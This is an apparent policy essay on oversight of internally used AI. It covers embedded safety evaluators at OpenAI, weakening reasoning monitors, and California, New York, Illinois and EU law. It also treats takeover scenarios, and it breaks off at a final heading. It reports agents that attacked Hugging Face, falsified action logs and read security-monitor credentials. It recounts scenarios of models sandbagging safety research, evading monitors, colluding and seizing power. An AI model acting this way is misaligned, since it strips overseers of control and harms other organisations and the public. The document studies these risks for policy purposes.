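Well before the attack, OpenAI had invited outsiders to test its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these tests as a way to check the company's safety claims and avoid blind spots. But outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Nobody would have tested the research model this way anyway, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

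On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published its priorities for these evaluations. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first priority was to examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages an activity's risks. Assessors should ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the stated conditions, and whether training rewards deception or reward hacking. They would give OpenAI time to fix problems before publishing their findings.

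OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them or their successors, including during internal deployment. OpenAI can't demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal publicly.

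METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will work with at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish results about such models. That restriction would have prevented it from telling the public what it found about the research model that led the July attack. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

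Several researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. This is a serious limitation. In the earlier incident, staff had seen the message board but the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't learned of it, and an outsider would probably discover such a failure from employees' conversations.

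OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. On 4 December, however, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale researchers thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

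### Visible reasoning as a weaker guide

Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading what models write as they reason, and this evidence is becoming less dependable. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

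A November study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing down their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Companies want better pretraining because it makes models more capable in general, so monitoring could get harder even if no company tries to make reasoning less visible.

Some design choices may also make a model's reasoning harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly, doing more work before writing anything. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

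In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors when testers instructed them to. This finding shows an ability rather than Astra's normal behavior, as Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend on written reasoning. The detectors in its new monitoring system partly meet this need because they inspect a model's internal activity, but the system's later stages still use whatever reasoning is available.

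### OpenAI and the six recommendations

| Recommendation | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Assess before internal use | April 2025: safeguards during development for models rated Critical | August: more evidence of alignment throughout training; September: proposal for safety cases |
| Limit permissions | Sandboxes, but with shared credentials and a shared package store | From 20 July: stronger isolation; from 7 August: stricter security for Astra |
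| Monitor agents | March 2026: nearly all internal coding agents | By 18 August: RL training and evaluations with tools, for models at Sol's level or higher |
| Give a named body the power to stop | An advisory group and a board committee | By 18 August: paged teams expected to pause work unless they can show the alarm is false |
| Admit outside checkers | February–March 2026: METR's assessment of four companies | July–August: investigation of the attack; 16 November: four embedded assessors |
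| Disclose to government and public | March 2026: account of monitoring | 21 July and 26 August: reports on the attack; September: research figures |

Permissions are the clearest case of a safeguard that came only after harm. Agents had been misusing the shared package store since May. OpenAI tightened access after the store crashed in early July, but it didn't rebuild its isolation until the agents had attacked another company. OpenAI had shown in March that it could monitor agents on a large scale, but it extended monitoring to training and evaluations in general only after the attack.

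OpenAI only partly meets the recommendation on the power to stop. Its Safety Advisory Group doesn't qualify, because the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. The board's committee oversees those decisions. The teams that receive pages can end an experiment in response to a particular alarm, but their authority doesn't extend to keeping a model out of research altogether. In August, OpenAI was still working out who could decide to pause work or restore it after a misalignment incident.

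OpenAI now tests alignment during training and treats internal deployment as a separate stage, but its published accounts don't show that every model must pass a test before researchers use it. The embedded assessments may provide better evidence, though their terms let OpenAI decide how much the assessors see.

OpenAI has been fairly open with the public about its monitoring, its pauses and the mistakes it made in July. It is much less clear whether OpenAI tells the government about a model's abilities and safeguards before staff start using it. The public learned about the research model only after its agents had broken into another company.

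## Laws that cover AI used only inside its developer

California requires the largest AI developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which start to apply in 2027. All three laws rely mostly on disclosure, and none requires a company to get permission before its staff start using a model. In the European Union, officials and lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies before a model's release.

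### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later reinforcement learning, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law applies to a developer once it starts training such a model, even if it never releases the model.

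SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A rogue deployment would be a clear case of evading control, but it would meet the definition only if harm on that scale were foreseeable.

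Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage these risks. It must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. The law doesn't set a standard for any of this, but it requires companies to follow their own frameworks. If OpenAI promises in its framework to have safeguards during the development of models with "Critical" hacking abilities, California's attorney general could sue the company for breaking that promise. This makes voluntary commitments more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

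A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Apollo wanted governments to have such information before internal deployment, but a summary sent every three months could arrive long after it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of each other, so staff could start using one model and move on to the next before the state received a summary.

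The public doesn't see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that legislators took internal-use assessments out of the bill's public disclosure requirements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A developer has to publish a transparency report on a model only when it makes that model available to others. SB 53 therefore didn't require such a report on Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plan to release.

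Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few incidents qualify. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured, and a third category requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

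The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify as deception to count under the law. It might qualify because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions, and OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities, not trying to make them deceive. But the falsification was mostly aimed at a scorer that didn't exist, and a lawyer could argue that it didn't subvert OpenAI's controls. Such a serious incident might therefore not count, which is a weakness of the law.

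SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and brief the company's officers and directors every quarter. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher without those duties who came across a message board like the one at OpenAI would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

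The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue ($1 million ÷ $500 million), and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Bad publicity would probably hurt them more than the penalty.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions and framework requirements are nearly identical to California's, and they also cover internal use. Large developers must send confidential summaries of internal risk assessments to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, normally every three months. A developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it can set any reasonable schedule itself.

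New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. It defines an incident as California does, so the doubt about the July attack applies here too. A shorter deadline also doesn't help much if nobody at the company recognises what has happened. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in May and June without understanding its importance.

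Under the RAISE Act, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. This is a little like licensing, but the statement mainly lists the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so the state can't use it to judge a model's safety. The new office can also issue rules that require further reporting, and this power may be more important.

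The act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model used only by staff in San Francisco might therefore fall outside it, but one colleague using it from a New York office could be enough to bring it in. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

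### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires the same kind of framework, which must explain how the developer manages risks from internal use and from models that get round oversight. Large developers don't have to publish the framework until January 2028, but most of the law's other duties start a year earlier, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

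In Illinois, as in the other two states, developers must regularly summarise their assessments of internal use for a state agency, here the emergency management and homeland security agency. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says they must also report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The penalties are the same as New York's.

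Illinois's whistleblower protections probably differ little from California's. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers them stronger, but the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that it mentions are all in California's SB 53 too.

The main advance in the Illinois law is that, from 2028, each large developer must pay an independent auditor to check every year whether it has complied. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the results will be public. California and New York only require a company to describe how it uses third parties, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a self-described policy commitment.

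An audit of compliance is narrower than METR's work inside the companies. If a company promises in its framework to monitor half of its agents, an auditor can confirm that it does so without asking whether half is enough. The audit should still catch a company that doesn't do what it says, and auditors have legal backing that METR lacks. The terms of METR's four-company assessment let a company withdraw quietly, while a company that refused an Illinois audit would break the law.

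### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to identify and reduce risks to society, according to Euronews (2026). The European Commission's list of risks includes loss of control, according to Fortune (2026). A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

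Under the code, companies should assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, which probably covers much internal use. But the code ties a company's report on a particular model to placing it on the market, so a company may never report on a model it keeps in-house.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $1 billion, the maximum fine would be $30 million, thirty times California's limit for a single violation. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation, and that a US address offers no protection.

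The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the act "very clearly" doesn't apply to these activities. Scannell also thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't police the testing, but argued that the act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

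The comparison is reasonable for the attack on Hugging Face, which also affected customers in the EU. But even if the Commission wins this argument, the official's version leaves out most of what matters in Cotra's scenario. Agents that quietly sabotaged safety research would have no effect on the market until the company released a product, and by then the damage might be hard to reverse. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, reports a broader claim by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, that the act covers a model's whole lifecycle.

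### The Commission's inquiries

In late August, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations, after finding the documents the companies had supplied voluntarily insufficient. The request to OpenAI concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the request to Anthropic concerned a model that got into three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Virkkunen said the other topics were external evaluation and the monitoring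 of models' use.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company broke the law.

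### Federal proposals in the United States

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

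A bill floated by US House lawmakers would let Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Such a scenario could occur before a model is released, as one did in July. But a company can only switch off models it knows are running. OpenAI had trouble finding every version of its research model in July, and a rogue deployment would try to avoid detection.

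By mid-September, the Senate had several proposals too. John Kennedy planned his own kill-switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had introduced a bipartisan bill on national security, civil liberties and labour. None had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Mark Warner said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", which suggests that many members didn't regard the July attack as one.

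Anthropic has proposed a bill of its own. Politico published the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, periodically evaluate AI companies and their models, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

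Regular evaluation of the companies would go further than an Illinois audit if evaluators could examine internal use. But the threshold for blocking a model is badly suited to takeover scenarios. Its numbers resemble those in SB 53, which help determine the risks companies must manage and disclose. Here they would limit when the government could act. If agents were slowly corrupting safety research, the danger might not look imminent until people had lost the ability to correct it.

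Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to revise it after the criticism (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker federal one, the public could have less protection against risks from internal use of AI.

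In September, OpenAI made a more limited proposal, arguing that AI companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Outsiders could then see how quickly agents were taking over research, even if the company never released the models involved. But if each company chose its own measures, the results would be hard to compare and easy to present favourably. Companies would also need to be required to report separately on agents' permissions, which OpenAI's own figures leave out.

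Authorities and courts may also apply older laws that don't mention AI models. Bot Mutiny lists a Federal Trade Commission demand for documents about safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit. Such cases may make companies more careful, but they mostly begin after someone has been harmed.

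### Objections to these laws

One objection is that reports on internal AI could help thieves, hackers and competitors. California's SB 53 addresses this by keeping the summaries confidential and letting companies redact published documents if they explain why. The harder problem is that few people can check whether a summary is honest or the assessment behind it is sound. An emergency services office may not have staff who can judge an argument about misaligned agents, and outside experts who could judge it can't read it.

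Companies also object to the cost. An analysis for the California State Assembly listed TechNet and other industry groups as opposed to SB 53 unless it was amended, though some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The final law largely exempts smaller developers, and New York's law closely follows it, which makes compliance simpler. Both states can also accept an incident report filed under an equivalent federal rule. A quarterly summary costs very little compared with OpenAI's new monitoring, which none of these laws specifically requires.

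The argument about rival countries resembles Karnofsky's point about inaction risk, that less careful companies elsewhere may get ahead if careful ones slow down. It is weak against the current state laws, because sending a summary doesn't delay research. It would be much stronger against a law that required companies to finish safety tests before using a model internally. Such a law would prevent domestic competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping the tests, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that the industry should slow down. But it wouldn't bind a developer in a country without similar rules. Even Europe and the United States don't agree on regulation, and Donald Trump threatened the EU with tariffs in July after it fined Google under a different law.

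Finally, a government could misuse the power to shut down AI systems. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), a conservative commentary on the AI Kill Switch Act, warns that officials could switch off the technology on a whim. This is a fair concern because the bill defines loss of control broadly, and agents often do things their developers didn't intend. A narrower definition and quick court review would help. Giving companies sole control of the switch is also risky, given Apollo's warning that a few insiders could gain enormous power.

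### Which of the six recommendations are law

The table leaves out the federal proposals because Congress has not passed them. New York's requirements start in January 2027. In Illinois, the reporting requirements start in 2027 and the framework and audit requirements start in 2028.

| Recommendation | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Assess before internal use | Partly: companies must describe how they review risks before extensive internal use, but they set the standard | Disputed before release |
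| Limit permissions | No specific duty, though frameworks must cover the security of unreleased weights | Disputed before release |
| Monitor agents | No specific duty, though frameworks must cover models that get round oversight | Disputed before release |
| Give a named body the power to stop | No: companies need only describe their internal governance | No specific duty |
| Admit outside checkers | Illinois only: annual compliance audits | The Commission can evaluate models, but its reach before release is disputed |
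| Disclose to government and public | Mostly to government: confidential summaries of internal risks and reports of some incidents | Companies must answer the Commission's requests |

The largest gaps concern limits on AI agents' permissions and the power to stop them, which are also where OpenAI's safeguards failed in July. In California, a company could close these gaps today by writing specific commitments into its framework, and the state could then enforce them. But these commitments are voluntary, and the company can amend its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

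## Whether a takeover would be decided inside an AI company

Laws on internal use are based on the assumption that a catastrophe could begin inside an AI company. In her August 2026 essay on the Hugging Face attack, Cotra went further, arguing that agents might take over the company and then use it to take over much more.

### From a hidden deployment to hard power

Cotra's argument is a chain of five steps:

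1. Agents inside an AI company set up a rogue deployment that is hidden and lasting.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that might find it.
3. They bring later, more capable models into the group and try to make those models share its aims.
4. As the company hands more work to agents, the group comes to run the company and its development of new AI.
5. Governments and militaries come to depend on these systems, and the group can then seize hard power, meaning control backed by force.

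Cotra's forecast covers only the ability to take the first step. She thought leading agents would likely be capable of establishing such a deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She didn't forecast a takeover by then, but called it "plausible" that a deployment could lead all the way to one. As for whether agents would try, she thought they might try very hard if their ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness made another jump like the one she saw between early 2026 and July.

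She also wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover. This was her impression of how severe the agents' behaviour had become, not an estimate that a takeover was more than 50% likely.

The whole chain is less likely than any one of its steps. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). At 50% each, the chance of all five would be about 3%. However, the later steps may be more likely than they look on their own, because they would be easier for agents that had already disabled the company's monitoring.

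Two of the steps have small precedents. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which could have helped with the second step. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra described an event closer to the third step. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the earlier agents' messages and completed one of their projects, which was to make OpenAI's system load easier versions of the programs they had to hack. Nobody had recruited the new agents. They continued the project because the messages were useful for their own tasks, so leaving good messages may be enough to pass a project from one model to the next. The last two steps have no real precedent.

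### The same stage in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage in much more detail. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. The scenario measures the effect with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms that the company makes in one week, not counting gains from buying more chips.

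| Date in the scenario | Model | Copies doing research | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Not given | 1.5 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 |

By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 could double the pace of progress. This is close to METR's rough estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, though the two figures measure different things. Real companies are much further from the later rows.

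The decision whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company comes in autumn 2027. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when its monitors add random noise to Agent-4, as if it had been putting some of its ability into sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. After a whistleblower leaks the evidence, the White House sets up a joint committee of company leaders and officials. Safety researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

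In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down. In Cotra's 2022 story, Magma's managers have a last day on which they can hold back. OpenBrain's committee has to choose when the company's research already depends on Agent-4, which is a harder choice and probably a more realistic one.

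Agent-4 never needs a rogue deployment, so the story skips Cotra's first step. Agent-4 keeps its official job, which includes much of the company's cybersecurity, and has no reason to escape while people keep giving it more responsibility.

AI 2027 doesn't claim to know when such powerful AI will arrive. In 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and they consider everything after 2026 much less certain. They also assume that Agent-3 and Agent-4 think in strings of numbers that people can't read. They expect people to notice misalignment much more easily if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English. OpenAI's July agents did reason in readable text, though newer models increasingly solve hard problems without doing so.

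### Whether computing power would hold research back

Fast research would help a misaligned group because new models would arrive before people had properly checked the old ones, and the company would pull ahead of everyone who might restrain it. But research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments require chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

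The calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. It has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also tripled. A 1% gain in efficiency must therefore bring about 1% more research effort, or progress slows. The same 1% gain adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point has recently made research about 9% more productive. The loop therefore returns

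0.065 × 9% ≈ 0.6%

more research effort, and extra people or chips have to supply the rest. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to make research about 15% more productive (0.065 × 15.4% ≈ 1%).

By this estimate, the loop is a little more than half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their inputs are very uncertain and see ample evidence that the 9% figure is rising. They also expect temporary growth spurts, as AI speeds up the parts of research where results take few resources to check and then runs into limits elsewhere. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, research can at most double its speed.

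Research output may also grow more slowly than the number of copies. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one. Copies of a single model may be especially likely to duplicate discoveries, since they tend to think alike. Someone also has to divide the work and combine the results, which OpenAI's July agents often did badly.

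Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an economic version of the objection. In one standard formula, if researchers and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. *AI 2027* gives a multiplier of 250 for an AI researcher vastly better than any human. But even at 30 times the present pace, a year of progress would take about 12 days, so that limit would do little to protect a company whose safety staff need months to investigate a model.

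*AI 2027* also assumes that experiments limit the pace of research. In September 2027, its 300,000 AI copies think about 50 times as fast as people, equivalent to 15 million people thinking at normal speed. They speed up progress only 50-fold because they have to wait for experiments. The disagreement is mostly about how much experiments slow research.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

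Chips would limit research less if agents could learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this by giving models eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for 40 hours.

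At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier was two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

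This weakens the argument from scarce chips, because agents that choose experiments twice as well help a company about as much as running each experiment twice as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The share of simulations in which better choice of experiments was enough to keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe these results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

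They also added the trend to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. The loop then sustains itself over most of the plausible range, but only if AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of the total. Earlier estimates put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models, and experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. These estimates suggest that companies haven't reached self-sustaining acceleration, though both are old for this field.

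The test also favours AI in some ways. Its tasks have quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. The quality of their final results doubled about every 15 months, much more slowly than their efficiency.

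An AI reviewer examined 540 final submissions and found that the models had only tuned, combined or modified published methods, not invented new ones. But the human experts didn't invent any either, so the test may not require invention. The test also gives every participant a problem to work on, and choosing the problem may be the most important part of research.

AI models' judgment about safety research seems to lag behind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. If this gap persists, agents could speed up work on more powerful models before they can help much in judging how to make those models safe.

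None of Cotra's steps strictly requires self-sustaining acceleration. Agents could corrupt a company's monitoring and its next model even at the present speed of research. Slower progress would mainly give people more time to detect the tampering, which would help a lot only if someone were looking for it.

### From a company to a state

Agents that completely controlled an AI company would still have no army or police force. A government could arrest the company's managers and cut off its electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. They think organisations won't let an AI system make critical decisions until it has proved reliable in less important work.

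Cotra replies in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that governments may have little choice but to use AI. They will need it to defend against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. For example, AI might find security holes faster than people can fix them, or let criminals commit fraud on an enormous scale. Each country's military would eventually rely on AI to defend against the others.

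*AI 2027* describes how this dependence could develop without a coup. Agent-5 gradually gains influence by advising officials well. It holds off on seizing power openly because people might still manage to switch it off. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing about the United States. Both countries then give their AI systems factories and weapons.

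This also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reliability. A misaligned system that wanted power would try hard to build a good record in less important work. Their argument applies better to a careless or erratic system, whose faults would show up before anyone gave it control of weapons.

The answer depends largely on whether progress in AI research carries over to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration possible, in which AI improves very quickly at finding better algorithms but much more slowly at other useful work. In that case, a group of agents could control a company's research for years without becoming indispensable to a government.

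Control of the company could still be decisive if people can't detect it and later models inherit the group's aims. But in *AI 2027*, people have a plausible chance of keeping control through December 2027, after Agent-5 has begun advising the government. Until then, officials outside the company could stop the system, but nearly everything they know about it comes from the company or from the system itself.

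### Rival companies and rival AI systems

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a clear lead over its American competitors. In reality, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. If one company's agents went rogue, the others could still use systems of similar ability to investigate and defend against them. Hugging Face did something like this in July, when it used an open-weight model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents.

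Cotra doubts that the companies will stay close together if AI greatly accelerates research. If two companies both did research at ten times the ordinary pace, a two-month lead would amount to 20 months of ordinary progress. She also thinks that misaligned systems with different aims might cooperate against people, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*.

Such a deal would be hard to enforce, since either system might break it. *AI 2027* suggests that the two systems could jointly design a successor that is bound to honour their agreement, then let it replace them both, but acknowledges that nobody could build such a successor today. July's cooperation is weak evidence that such a deal would hold, because the agents were copies of the same or similar models and had similar goals.

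The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story by putting two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. The government orders OpenBrain's Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. Human experts find the results ambiguous because Agent-4 has altered its own records and cast suspicion on Elara-3, but the president shuts Agent-4 down anyway.

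By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal its weights and has allied itself with China's leading model. It later posts its weights across the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. Competition therefore helps people win the struggle inside OpenBrain but also gives Agent-4 places to operate outside the company. If rivals are this close, the outcome inside one company, good or bad, may settle much less than Cotra's chain suggests. Cotra acknowledges that a close race also gives each company less time for safety work.

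### Agents that wanted a score

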